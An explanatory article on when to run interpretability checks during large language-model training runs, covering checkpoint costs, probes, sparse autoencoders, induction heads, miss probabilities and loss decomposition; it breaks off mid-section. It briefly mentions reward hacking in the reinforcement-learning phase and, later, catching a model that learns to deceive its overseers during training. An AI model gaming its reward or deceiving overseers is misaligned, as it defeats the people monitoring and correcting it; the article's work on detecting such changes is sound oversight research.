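# Scheduling interpretability checks during large training runs

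## Training runs, checkpoints and internal checks

Scheduling interpretability checks means deciding when during a neural network's training to examine its internals. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Most of their work concerns finished models, but some also examine models during training, because abilities and bad dispositions form at particular times. Someone who catches one forming can look for its cause, change the training or stop it. A large run has hundreds of thousands of steps and each examination takes time and computation, so nobody can examine the model at every step.

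### Steps, batches and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights. A program draws a batch of text from the training data and splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how badly those predictions fit the actual text. An algorithm called the optimizer then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. Each update, made from one batch, is a training step, and a training run is the whole sequence of steps.

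Researchers measure progress through a run in steps or tokens, and use the batch size to convert between them. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports that OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, trained for 1,454,000 steps on roughly 3 trillion tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens a step. Engineers sometimes change the batch size partway through a run, in which case no single conversion rate applies to the whole run.

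A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one training step. Engineers save checkpoints mainly to recover from crashes, so they usually also save the optimizer's state, the running averages of past updates that it needs to resume properly. Most inspections don't need the optimizer's state, which is one reason why saving a checkpoint and inspecting it require different amounts of resources.

Training usually passes through several phases. In pretraining, by far the longest in tokens, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge and varied collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same kind of objective but uses a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and each step makes highly rated answers more likely. This phase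 can lead to reward hacking, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a model finding a route to high scores while the quality that users care about falls. Each phase has its own steps and checkpoints, and the scheduling problem arises in all of them. Much of the evidence comes from pretraining because public collections of checkpoints, such as Pythia, cover that phase.

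### Kinds of internal check

The usual way to assess a checkpoint is to give it tasks and score its outputs. An internal check instead examines its weights or its activations, which are the numbers the network's layers produce as they process an input. Barez and colleagues point out that an ability can appear suddenly in behaviour even though the mechanism behind it developed gradually, so an internal check may reveal the ability earlier than scoring outputs would.

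A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to a model's activations. To test whether a checkpoint represents past tense, for example, the researcher runs labelled sentences through it, records an activation vector *h* for each at some layer, and fits a vector *w* and an offset *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for the rest. High accuracy on new sentences means that the information is present at that training step and easy to read off, but not necessarily that the model uses it. A probe fitted to one checkpoint degrades on another, as Barez and colleagues explain, because the two may encode the same information along different directions. If an old probe's accuracy drops, the researcher has to fit a new one to find out whether the information is gone or is only encoded differently.

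A sparse autoencoder can help show what a checkpoint represents, including things nobody thought to look for, because the researcher need not name a property beforehand. It is a small auxiliary network that rebuilds each activation vector *h* as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. An encoder turns *h* into a list of coefficients *f*, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder multiplies them by the dictionary *D* to give a reconstruction *ĥ* = *Df* + *b*. In a common version, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α‖*f*‖₁, where α sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Many of the resulting directions, known as features, respond to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or a bug in computer code. As with probes, comparing checkpoints is difficult, because a feature in one checkpoint's dictionary has no automatic counterpart in the next one's.

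A crosscoder addresses this by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints together (other versions span the layers of one model). Each feature has one coefficient for a given input but a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint, and the length of that direction indicates how strongly the checkpoint represents the feature. A length near zero at step 10,000 and a large one at step 20,000 suggests that the feature formed in between. The researcher can train a crosscoder only once all the checkpoints it compares exist. Barez and colleagues warn that features which merely drift can show up as false differences in comparisons of this kind.

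Circuit scores are much narrower, since each measures how closely one attention head follows the pattern of attention that a particular job requires. Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, contain many of these heads. At each token position, a head distributes weight over the positions up to and including that one and carries information forward from wherever the weight is high. To score heads for the copying job described below, Xu fed each checkpoint 2,000 synthetic sequences in which one token occurs twice, then divided a head's attention to the relevant earlier position by a uniform baseline. Xu counted a head as doing the job if this ratio was 50 or more. One head in the model Pythia 1B scored 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion, the next checkpoint in the sample.

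Such a score measures only whether a given head does a given job at a given step, and tracking only the heads that do the job at the end of training is risky. Xu scored every head again at every checkpoint and compared the heads that first did the copying with those that did it at the end. Only about a third of the heads in either group were in both. In OLMoE, a model of a different design, the ratios of the two strongest early heads fell from above 150 to 3 or less while other heads took over.

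The local learning coefficient is usually a single number for the whole network. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics concerned with models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Around a checkpoint's weights, the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher fill a volume *V*(ε). As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as *V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the coefficient. For example, in a model with two weights *x* and *y*, if the loss rises as *x*² + *y*², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss rises as *x*² and *y* has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. The coefficient is lower when the weights can change more freely without raising the loss much, and researchers read a low value as a simpler solution.

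For real networks, researchers estimate λ by random sampling around the checkpoint. A change in the estimate suggests that the complexity of the model's solution has changed, but does not show what the model has learned. The definition of λ also assumes a local minimum of the loss, which a model in the middle of training has generally not reached. Barez and colleagues report that estimates of λ change at the same points in training as identifiable developments in transformers, but that researchers have mostly matched the two after training was over.

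### Induction heads

The standard example of an abrupt internal change in language models is the formation of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. After A B … A, it raises the probability of B. For example, if an article mentions "Ada Lindqvist" and later has "Ada" again, the head makes "Lindqvist" more likely to come next, even if the name never occurred in the training data.

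Two heads in different layers produce this effect. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Lindqvist" also holds information about "Ada". When "Ada" recurs, the induction head in the later layer matches it against that information, attends to "Lindqvist" and copies that token into the prediction. An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this because it has no earlier head to supply the information. Since the induction head depends on the previous-token head, the previous-token head is a natural precursor to watch for during training. This dependence does not hold strictly in every model, because GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, shows signs of a second mechanism that uses the positions of repeated tokens.

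Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) first described the transition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study of 34 transformers at the AI company Anthropic. They measured in-context learning, the benefit a model gets from having more preceding text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. The benefit was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) before about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window in models with more than one layer, and the loss curve showed a bump. For the large models, the window came one to two per cent of the way through training.

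A coincidence in time could have another cause, so the team modified the architecture to let a single layer perform the whole operation. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Olsson and colleagues considered the causal evidence strong for small attention-only models, but their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models was correlational.

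In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) looked for the precursor in public checkpoints. In OLMo-2, a successor to OLMo, a previous-token head had formed by 1 billion tokens, when the model showed no ability to copy repeated sequences. The model had that ability at 21 billion tokens. This order fits the mechanism, but the transition could have happened anywhere in that 20-billion-token gap. The order also depends on what counts as the precursor. Xu set the milestone at thirty previous-token heads, which OLMo 1B reached at 117 billion tokens, long after three induction heads had passed the threshold at 23 billion. One good previous-token head may be enough for induction to start, so a count of thirty is a poor early warning.

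The other standard example is grokking, in which a small network fits its training data early, stays near chance on unseen examples for a long time and then abruptly generalises. In networks that learn modular addition, researchers have found that the circuit for the general solution grows gradually while test accuracy is still near chance.

### The scheduling problem

A run has *T* steps, and an examiner who can check only *n* of them, with *n* far smaller than *T*, has to choose which ones. Xu examined ten checkpoints of OLMo 1B, about one step in every 145,000. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, at steps 56,000 and 126,000, the share of heads that act as attention sinks (heads that put disproportionate weight on the first token whatever the text) rose from 7 to 70 per cent. The ten checks cannot show whether the rise took 70,000 steps or 700.

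Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of their small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, which puts about fifty snapshots in the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. They saved snapshots of their large models at step numbers that doubled each time. Where the batch size stayed constant, those snapshots fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, with only one inside the window.

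An examiner who knew when a transition would happen could put every check there, but the timing is seldom known beforehand. The loss curve helps little, because most transitions are too small to show up on it. Induction is an exception, and Barez and colleagues stress that a smooth curve is no evidence that nothing happened. Timings from one model also can't be safely applied to another. Xu's screen first found induction heads in Pythia 1B at about 6 billion tokens, whereas OLMoE already had them at its earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion, so its public checkpoints don't show them forming. Timing varies somewhat even between runs that differ only in their random seed. In thirty small models that Howe trained with otherwise identical settings, induction appeared anywhere between step 5,650 and step 7,400. There may also be no single moment to find. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly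 from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), the probability of the right answer on a copying task jumps at different training steps for different samples of that task.

How much the timing of checks matters depends on how models learn. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed a research agenda built around transitions during training. They argued that detecting these transitions could show "when and where to look" with interpretability tools. They also listed ways the agenda might fail, two of which affect scheduling. If most structure forms gradually, an examiner can interpolate between widely spaced checks and lose little. If transitions are almost constant somewhere in the network, an alarm that responds to all of them will rarely stop. Careful timing is useful between these extremes, when important changes are abrupt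 but fairly rare.

Researchers have seldom tested schedules against one another, but those in use or under discussion fall into three families. The first and simplest is fixed spacing, with a check every so many steps throughout the run. The second is to check more often early in the run, when a great deal is thought to form. This usually means logarithmic spacing, where the step number of each check is a fixed multiple of the previous one. A course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommends 8 to 15 checkpoints spaced this way, for instance at steps 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and so on, including some from before and after the change being studied. This is sensible advice for a finished run, where a student can go back for another checkpoint, but it is hard to follow during a live run because nobody yet knows whether the change has happened.

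In the remaining family of methods, the examiner frequently records a quantity that takes little compute to measure, and runs the compute-heavy check when that quantity crosses a threshold. The examiner then doesn't have to guess in advance when every check will be needed, provided that the quantity changes when something important is happening and stays steady otherwise.

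## What a check costs, and why saving differs from inspecting

Copying the model's state out of the training machines for an internal check can slow or stop the run, and the copy takes up storage. The analysis uses computing time, and somebody has to read the result. A check can need little of one of these resources and a great deal of another, so it helps to estimate them separately.

Pythia 12B, the largest model in the public Pythia collection, is a convenient yardstick. It has about 12 billion weights and trained for 143,000 steps. *Pythia* (2023) reports that this took 72,300 A100-hours on 256 GPUs (an A100-hour is one Nvidia A100 chip working for an hour). One training step therefore took about 7 seconds, or 1,820 A100-seconds across all the GPUs.

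### Slowing the run

During training, the model sits in GPU memory. *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of saving it. Training pauses while the GPUs copy the state to the host machine's ordinary memory, then resumes while a background process writes the copy to disk. The pause grows with the amount of data. Copying 16 GB takes more than a second over an older type of connection that carries about 12 GB a second.

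*CHECKMATE* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much saving at every step slows training. The test model had 1.3 billion weights and normally took 1.77 seconds a step on four machines. Stopping for each save made training 9.5 times slower. Saving in the background made it 8.45 times slower, and dividing the work among the four machines brought that down to 3.5 times.

Those slowdowns come from an extreme schedule. The first works out to a stall of about 15 seconds per save, so saving every 1,000 steps would lengthen the same run by less than one per cent. Even with a save every 20 steps, the background method in PyTorch, a widely used training library, reduced training speed by only about 5 per cent on average.

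Inspecting the model on the training machines can waste more time than saving it does, because every other GPU waits while a few do the work. If one GPU in a 256-GPU run spent 36 seconds on an analysis while the rest sat idle, the pause would use more than 9,000 GPU-seconds, as much as five training steps. Copying the weights to a separate machine and inspecting them there while training continues is usually better.

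### Storing the state

One checkpoint of a 12-billion-parameter model takes 24 GB at 2 bytes per weight. The Pythia project released 154 checkpoints for each model. For a model of this size, they take 3.7 TB, which is easily affordable. Keeping the weights from all 143,000 training steps would take 3.4 PB, more than 900 times as much.

Including the optimizer's state makes a checkpoint much larger. Modern training does most of its arithmetic with 2-byte numbers, Zhang and colleagues explain, but for every weight the optimizer also keeps a more precise 4-byte copy and two 4-byte running averages. These add 12 bytes per weight to the 2-byte working copy. Zhang and colleagues put a full checkpoint at about 16 GB per billion weights, eight times the size of the 2-byte weights alone.

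| Contents | One checkpoint | 154 checkpoints | All 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, 2 bytes each | 24 GB | 3.7 TB | 3.4 PB |
| Full state, about 16 bytes per weight | 192 GB | 29.6 TB | 27.5 PB |

Activations can take up even more room. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, for which the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. That is over six times the space needed to save Pythia 12B's weights at every training step. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data for the successor project, which covers the Gemma 3 models. A researcher can recompute activations from the checkpoint and the text, so when space is short it makes sense to keep the checkpoint rather than the activations.

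### Computing the analysis

A linear probe on a hundred prompts needs about as little computation as any internal check. If each prompt has 200 tokens, the model has to process 20,000. A Pythia training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and computing activations alone takes roughly a third of the arithmetic of training on the same text. The check therefore needs about 0.3 per cent of the computation in one step, or 6 A100-seconds. Fitting the classifier adds very little. There seem to be no published timings for a probe of this size or for circuit scores, which also require only a pass over some prompts.

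*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that Pythia 12B took about 36 A100-seconds to write 128 answers to a school mathematics problem. This timing is a rough upper limit for a check that only reads prompts, because writing answers one token at a time is slower.

Checks that each take little compute can still add up. The same paper reports a total of at least 81,000 A100-hours for nine models at eight checkpoints each, more than it took to train Pythia 12B. That total assumes 320,000 answers to each of 128 problems. The paper's text gives a minimum of 32,000 answers, which would reduce the total to about 8,100 hours, so one of the two numbers is probably a mistake. Either way, the total is high because of the number of samples. The compute needed for probes can also grow with the amount of data. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution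 of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained theirs on 100 million tokens per feature, 5,000 times as many as in the hundred-prompt example.

Sparse autoencoders take much more compute because the researcher has to train a new network. The whole Gemma Scope suite used about 15 per cent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Spread over 400 autoencoders, that is an average of about 0.04 per cent each, although the suite also covers a smaller and a larger model. Training one such autoencoder, for a single layer, at each of 154 checkpoints would add about 6 per cent to the compute of a run like Gemma 2 9B's. The compute depends heavily on the amount of training text. The Gemma Scope team used 4 to 16 billion tokens per autoencoder, while Ge and colleagues used only 800 million.

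Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders over 32 checkpoints at once, and they note that memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. They don't report GPU-hours, but their settings allow a rough estimate. For Pythia 6.9B, the crosscoder had 32,768 features and read vectors of 4,096 numbers. With a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint, it had about 8.6 billion weights, more than the model itself. Running 800 million tokens through half the layers of every checkpoint and then training the crosscoder would take just under 2 per cent of the computation used in the original training run. That is about 600 A100-hours if the chips work as efficiently as they did in training, or a little under 20 A100-hours per checkpoint. Dictionaries that span several layers need more computation. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes special software that keeps this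 computation roughly proportional to the number of layers.

Estimating the local learning coefficient takes little compute for small models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) reports that training a small language model and estimating its coefficient at the end took about 30 minutes on one A100. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight sampling chains of 4,000 steps each and discarded the first 2,500 steps of every chain. This took about an hour per training run on a TPU, Google's equivalent of a GPU.

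With those settings, the method would take a great deal of compute on a large model. Each sampling step computes a gradient (the direction in which to change the weights to alter the loss fastest), as a training step does. Eight chains of 4,000 steps require 32,000 gradients, each on a batch of 1,024 examples. Pythia's training batches also held 1,024 sequences, so one estimate for Pythia 12B would take as much compute as 32,000 training steps, or 22 per cent of the run, which is too much for a routine check. Batches of 32 sequences would reduce this to about 500 A100-hours, but the estimate might be noisier. The sampler's settings also need tuning, and each combination tried requires another estimate.

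In an automated audit, a second language model prompts the checkpoint at length, sometimes using interpretability tools, and reports the results. There seems to be no published figure for the compute needed to run such an audit at successive checkpoints. At the speed reported for mathematics answers, Pythia 12B would need at least 1.5 A100-hours for a thousand conversations with twenty answers each. A real audit would take more compute, because long and varied conversations are slower to process and the auditing model also has to run.

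| Check | Approximate price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on 100 prompts, Pythia 12B | 6 A100-seconds | Arithmetic |
| 128 sampled answers, Pythia 12B | 36 A100-seconds | Published timing |
| Sparse autoencoder for one layer, Pythia 6.9B, 800 million tokens | 20 A100-hours | Arithmetic from published settings |
| Crosscoder over 32 checkpoints, Pythia 6.9B | 600 A100-hours | Arithmetic from published settings |
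| Local learning coefficient, Pythia 12B | 500 to 16,000 A100-hours | Arithmetic from small-model settings |
| Automated audit, 1,000 conversations, Pythia 12B | More than 1.5 A100-hours | Arithmetic, excluding the auditing model |

### Reading the results

A probe's accuracy or a learning coefficient is a single number, so a program can compare it with the previous one. Features take much longer to check. Reading all 32,768 features of the Pythia 6.9B crosscoder, at one minute each, would take one person about 14 working weeks. Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out features of known types, such as induction. To rate complexity, they had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, describe and score 100 randomly sampled features, using the ten strongest examples of each. They don't report how many hours people spent on the rest of the work, and figures for staff time generally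 seem to be unpublished.

A check is also less useful during a live run when its results take a long time to interpret. If a researcher spends an eight-hour working day interpreting a result, Pythia 12B would complete about 4,000 more training steps before anyone could act on it.

### Saving on one schedule and inspecting on another

Saving the weights of a 12-billion-parameter model takes seconds and 24 GB, whereas inspecting them can take hundreds of GPU-hours, so there's no good reason to do both equally often. An examiner can save many checkpoints, inspect a few, and go back to the others if something interesting turns up. Ge and colleagues worked this way with Pythia's public checkpoints. They chose 32 of the 154, including all 20 from before step 10,000 because they expected a lot to happen early in training.

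Dense saving is especially useful for finding when a change happened. Xu's checks of OLMo 1B, for example, left a gap of 70,000 steps around the rise in attention-sink heads. With a saved checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a researcher could inspect the middle one, decide which half contains the rise and repeat. Seven inspections would narrow the gap to 1,000 steps. This works if the change happens once and lasts. If a state appears and vanishes between two inspected checkpoints, the researcher has no reason to search between them.

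Inspecting checkpoints later may reveal a problem too late to prevent it. A scientist who wants to know how induction heads form can learn as much from a complete archive as from watching the run live. But a developer who wants to stop a model from learning to deceive its overseers needs to catch this during the run. Afterward, the model will have kept training with the bad disposition, and the developer can only retrain it, try to repair it or abandon it.

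A compromise is to save often but keep only recent checkpoints. The training program overwrites its oldest checkpoint each time it saves a new one, and stops overwriting if an alarm goes off. For example, a program that saves a 12-billion-parameter model every 10 steps and keeps the latest 100 checkpoints covers the last 1,000 steps. The weights take 2.4 TB. At Pythia's speed, 1,000 steps take about two hours, so the alarm has to go off within two hours of the change that triggers it. If someone checked the signal only once a day, the history would have to be at least twelve times as long.

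The program can keep a longer history by thinning out older checkpoints instead of deleting them all. It might keep one every 10 steps for the last 1,000 steps, one every 100 for the last 10,000, and one every 1,000 before that. By the end of the Pythia run, it would have about 320 checkpoints, or 7.8 TB of weights. If an alarm came late, checkpoints from earlier in the run would still be available, though spaced further apart.

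Storing the optimizer's state in this history makes the history eight times larger, but it lets engineers return to a point before the change and train differently from there. Zhang and colleagues describe teams that already do something similar when the loss behaves strangely, returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches that seemed to cause the trouble. They also report that Google's PaLM team took snapshots in memory every ten minutes and made full saves at set intervals. Those snapshots were for recovering from crashes, but engineers could use the same system to respond to an interpretability alarm.

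With ordinary methods, saving a full state every few steps slows training noticeably. Checkmate, Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, avoids this by saving the state without involving the GPUs. In the kind of training it supports, groups of GPUs work on different parts of a batch and exchange gradients over the network at every step. Checkmate has the network switches send a second copy of the combined gradients to a few servers without GPUs. Those servers hold their own copy of the model and the optimizer's state and apply the same updates, so their copy continues to match the one being trained.

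Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 12 GPU machines with models of up to 13 billion weights, and training ran as fast as it did without checkpoints. They have only calculations for larger runs. They estimate that the extra servers would need 166,000 machine-hours for Llama 3 405B, a Meta model trained on about 16,000 GPUs. Large runs also commonly divide the weights and the optimizer's state among GPUs so that no single GPU holds a full copy, and the researchers left these methods for future work.

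Checkmate saves a checkpoint at every iteration but keeps only the latest one, which is all crash recovery requires. Keeping every state would still take the petabytes calculated above. Checkmate's appeal for interpretability is that an examiner could copy the weights from the extra servers at any chosen step without disturbing the GPUs. The servers seem to have some time to spare. For a model of 6.7 billion weights, one of them needed about half a second to apply an update, while a training step took more than two seconds. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only crash recovery, so it is still unknown whether frequent copying would make the servers fall behind.

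### Recovering a lost state by replay

A training run is a long calculation, and repeating it exactly reproduces every intermediate state. A team can therefore record almost nothing the first time, decide later which steps matter, and run the training again to recover the states at those steps.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, used this method to obtain checkpoints for a study of whether similar-looking networks respond alike to a change in training. The networks were one-layer transformers trained on modular addition for 30,000 steps. Truong first scanned each run every 100 steps without saving checkpoints, recording the loss, the accuracy, the overall size of the weights and a hash of the model's state. A hash is a short string computed from data, and in practice it changes if even one bit of the data changes.

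Truong then applied a fixed rule to the scan records to choose which steps to study, and trained each network again from the same random seed. The program saved the state only at the chosen steps. At each one it compared the hash, the training loss and the size of the weights with the scan records, and stopped the run if they didn't match. For the main set of 20 runs, this produced 145 checkpoints out of about 6,000 scanned points. The method required a second round of training, which is trivial for a one-layer network on a single workstation. For Pythia 12B, a full replay would take another 72,300 A100-hours.

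The hash is important because a replay can go wrong without obvious signs. Two runs that have diverged may still show the same rounded accuracy. Truong had to set the GPU software to use only deterministic methods, then tested the setup by continuing training twice from early, middle and late checkpoints. The two continuations from each checkpoint had to match bit for bit in their weights, optimizer state and outputs.

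Reproducing training steps exactly is much harder on a large cluster, mainly because computers round the results of addition. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. GPUs constantly add up gradients from one another, and the order can depend on how many GPUs there are, how they are connected and which method the communication software uses. A tiny difference at one step changes the weights slightly, which changes every later gradient.

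Large runs rarely keep the same hardware from start to finish. Zhang and colleagues report that OPT-175B, another Meta model, restarted more than 105 times in 33 days, and that Llama 3 was interrupted about every three hours. Machines may be swapped or regrouped after a failure. Engineers also intervene manually, such as by skipping data or changing the numerical precision, and a replay has to repeat every intervention at the right step. Deterministic methods can also be slower, and a team would have to use them throughout the original run to keep the option of a replay.

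Replaying a short stretch of training is more practical than replaying the whole run. If engineers save the full state of a 12-billion-parameter model every 1,000 steps, the saves take up about 27 TB over the whole run. To recover any step in between, they restart from the nearest earlier save and train for at most 1,000 steps, using the same batches in the same order. At Pythia's speed, 1,000 steps take two hours on the original 256 GPUs, or about 500 A100-hours. A short replay also gives rounding differences less time to grow and is less likely to require reproducing a hardware failure.

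Bhardwaj and colleagues provide some evidence that a restarted run can reproduce an uninterrupted one on a small cluster. They trained an image classifier on four machines for 500 steps, then trained it again, stopping at every second step and restoring the saved state. The two loss curves overlapped completely. However, matching losses are a weaker test than Truong's matching hashes, and the result may not hold on thousands of machines. An inexact replay of a large run may still show roughly how a change unfolded, but a researcher can't assume that the change happened at the same step in the original run.

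## How a schedule can miss a transition

Suppose an examiner checks a model every 1,000 steps and induction heads form at step 5,200. The examiner finds them 800 steps late, at the step 6,000 check. A delay is the mildest failure, because induction heads normally persist to the end of the run, so a later check can still find them.

A transient state disappears, or stops being visible, before training ends. If one begins at step 5,200 and ends at step 5,500, no check falls inside it and the examiner has no reason to suspect it existed. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe synthetic experiments in which models learned to work out answers from examples in the prompt, then switched to memorised answers while the training loss was still falling. Pythia-70m, one of the smallest Pythia models, also loses its induction ability late in training.

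A check run at the right step can also miss a change that its method can't detect. For example, a probe for past tense can't detect induction heads. More frequent checks shorten delays and catch more transient states, but they don't help if the method is wrong for the change.

### Delay and the chance of a miss

If checks run every *D* steps and give their results immediately, and a persistent transition is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, the examiner finds it *D*/2 steps late on average and *D* steps late at worst. With checks every 1,000 steps, those delays are 500 and 1,000 steps.

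A check catches a transient state lasting *w* steps, where *w* is shorter than the interval *D* between checks, only if the state begins within the *w* steps before the check. Those are *w* of *D* equally likely starting points, so the schedule misses the state with probability 1 − *w*/*D*. If the state lasts *D* steps or longer, at least one check must fall inside it.

Real checks are imperfect. If a check inside the state detects it with probability *s*, the chance of a miss rises to 1 − *s*·*w*/*D*. For a state that lasts 300 steps, the formula gives these results:

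| Steps between checks | Chance of a miss, *s* = 1 | Chance of a miss, *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 76% |
| 500 | 40% | 52% |
| 300 | 0% | 20% |

With checks every 1,000 steps, replacing the imperfect method with a perfect one lowers the chance of missing the transition only from 76 to 70 per cent. Keeping the imperfect method and checking twice as often lowers it to 52 per cent. When checks are this sparse, an examiner with a reasonably good method usually gains more from extra checks than from a better method.

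The assumption that a change happens at a random moment can fail. Engineers often change the learning rate or the mixture of training data at a round-numbered step, and examiners tend to check at round-numbered steps too. If a new data mixture at step 10,000 produces a state that lasts from step 10,100 to step 10,400, checks at every multiple of 1,000 will miss it. If the examiner instead picks the first check at random from the first *D* steps and then checks every *D* steps, the formula holds no matter when the change happens.

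### Why repeating a check may not help

With checks every 100 steps, three fall inside a 300-step state. If their results were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of success, all three would fail 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Repeated checks with one method are rarely independent. The examiner runs the same prompts and reads the same layer, and the weights have changed little in 100 steps, so whatever caused one check to fail will probably cause the next to fail too. Suppose a probe can never detect one state in ten, because the model represents it in a layer the probe doesn't read, and detects each of the others with probability 8/9 per check. Its average success rate is still 80 per cent, but three checks will all miss the state about 10.1 per cent of the time, and further checks cannot bring that below 10 per cent.

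The same problem delays the detection of persistent transitions. If checks run every 1,000 steps and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the transition, the average delay rises from 500 to 750 steps, because detection takes 1.25 checks on average. If a probe reads the wrong layer, the transition goes undetected for the rest of the run. Some of the repeated checks are therefore better replaced with a different method, such as a probe at another layer or a test of the model's outputs.

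### Small jumps under a smooth loss curve

The training program records the loss at every step, so no change can fall between two readings. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most changes affect only a small part of that text, which can make them hard to see in the average.

A new skill that matters for one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 nats reduces the average loss by 0.0003 nats. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of about 3 nats, chance moves the average of a 2.1-million-token batch by about 0.002 nats from one step to the next, roughly seven times as much. Averaging over many steps reduces this noise, but the loss also falls for other reasons during those steps.

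Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the whole smooth curve might consist of such jumps. They suggest that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and at any moment the model either has it or doesn't. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls for each one follows a power law. If the quanta are numbered from the most to the least used, a random token needs number *k* with probability

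*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^−(α+1),

where α is a positive constant. In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum, and learning it lowers the loss on that token from *b* to *a*. Learning quantum *k* therefore lowers the average loss by (*b* − *a*)*p*ₖ. After the model has learned the first *n*, the average loss is *a* plus an amount proportional to *n*^−α. This is a smooth power law, of the kind that researchers observe in real models, even though every part of it is a jump.

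Michaud and colleagues also suggest that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum may be proportional to 1/*p*ₖ. With α = 0.4, the value in their main experiment, the model would then learn only about a fifth of its quanta in the first tenth of training. Most of the jumps would come later, when each one affects less of the text and lowers the loss by less.

That experiment used 500 artificial tasks. Each input was a string of bits, and the answer depended on whether the number of ones at three positions was odd or even. Each task had its own three positions. The most common task supplied about a third of the examples, and the hundredth most common supplied only about one in 1,800. On each task, a small network's loss stayed level, dropped and levelled off again. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly.

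In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured this effect with 64 similar tasks. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop on the median task. The model generally learned more frequent tasks first, but frequency alone doesn't determine the order, because a skill is also easier to learn when the model already has the parts that skill requires. When a task combined two calculations, the loss fell in two stages, with a plateau after the model had learned one of the calculations.

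They also trained a small transformer to write numbers in words and split its learning into 13 candidate units. Three of these formed almost entirely before the first checkpoint saved after the start of training, so the checkpoints couldn't show how those units developed.

The evidence from ordinary text is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. Some tokens became easy to predict at one particular model size, as the theory predicts if they depend on a single quantum. For most tokens, the loss improved over several sizes, which might mean that they depend on many quanta but could equally reflect gradual learning. Each size had only one training run, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. The study also compared different models rather than steps within a run. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption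 is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Minniti and colleagues haven't tested their version of the theory on natural language. The artificial tasks do establish that a smooth loss curve is compatible with many abrupt changes.

### Separating the jumps with POLCA

If the average loss hides the jumps, one remedy is to break the loss into parts. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) presents a method, POLCA, that follows the loss on each token separately and divides each token's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved.

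Between two checkpoints, the weights move by some amount Δθ. If *g* is the gradient of the loss on one token, that loss changes by approximately *g*·Δθ. The movement can be split into perpendicular directions, and a direction *b* of length one contributes

(*b*·*g*)(*b*·Δθ),

to which POLCA adds a small correction for curvature. Adding up these contributions over the run gives a curve for every token and direction, which shows how much of the improvement on that token came from movement along that direction. To choose the directions, the researchers go through a series of checkpoints and at each one add the direction in which the loss curves most strongly, apart from those already chosen. A clustering program then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

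The researchers first tried POLCA on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of a sum require a carry. In 907 + 526, for instance, 7 and 6 make 13, so the model has to carry a 1 into the tens column. They wanted to see whether the clusters would separate digits that need a carry from those that don't, without using labels.

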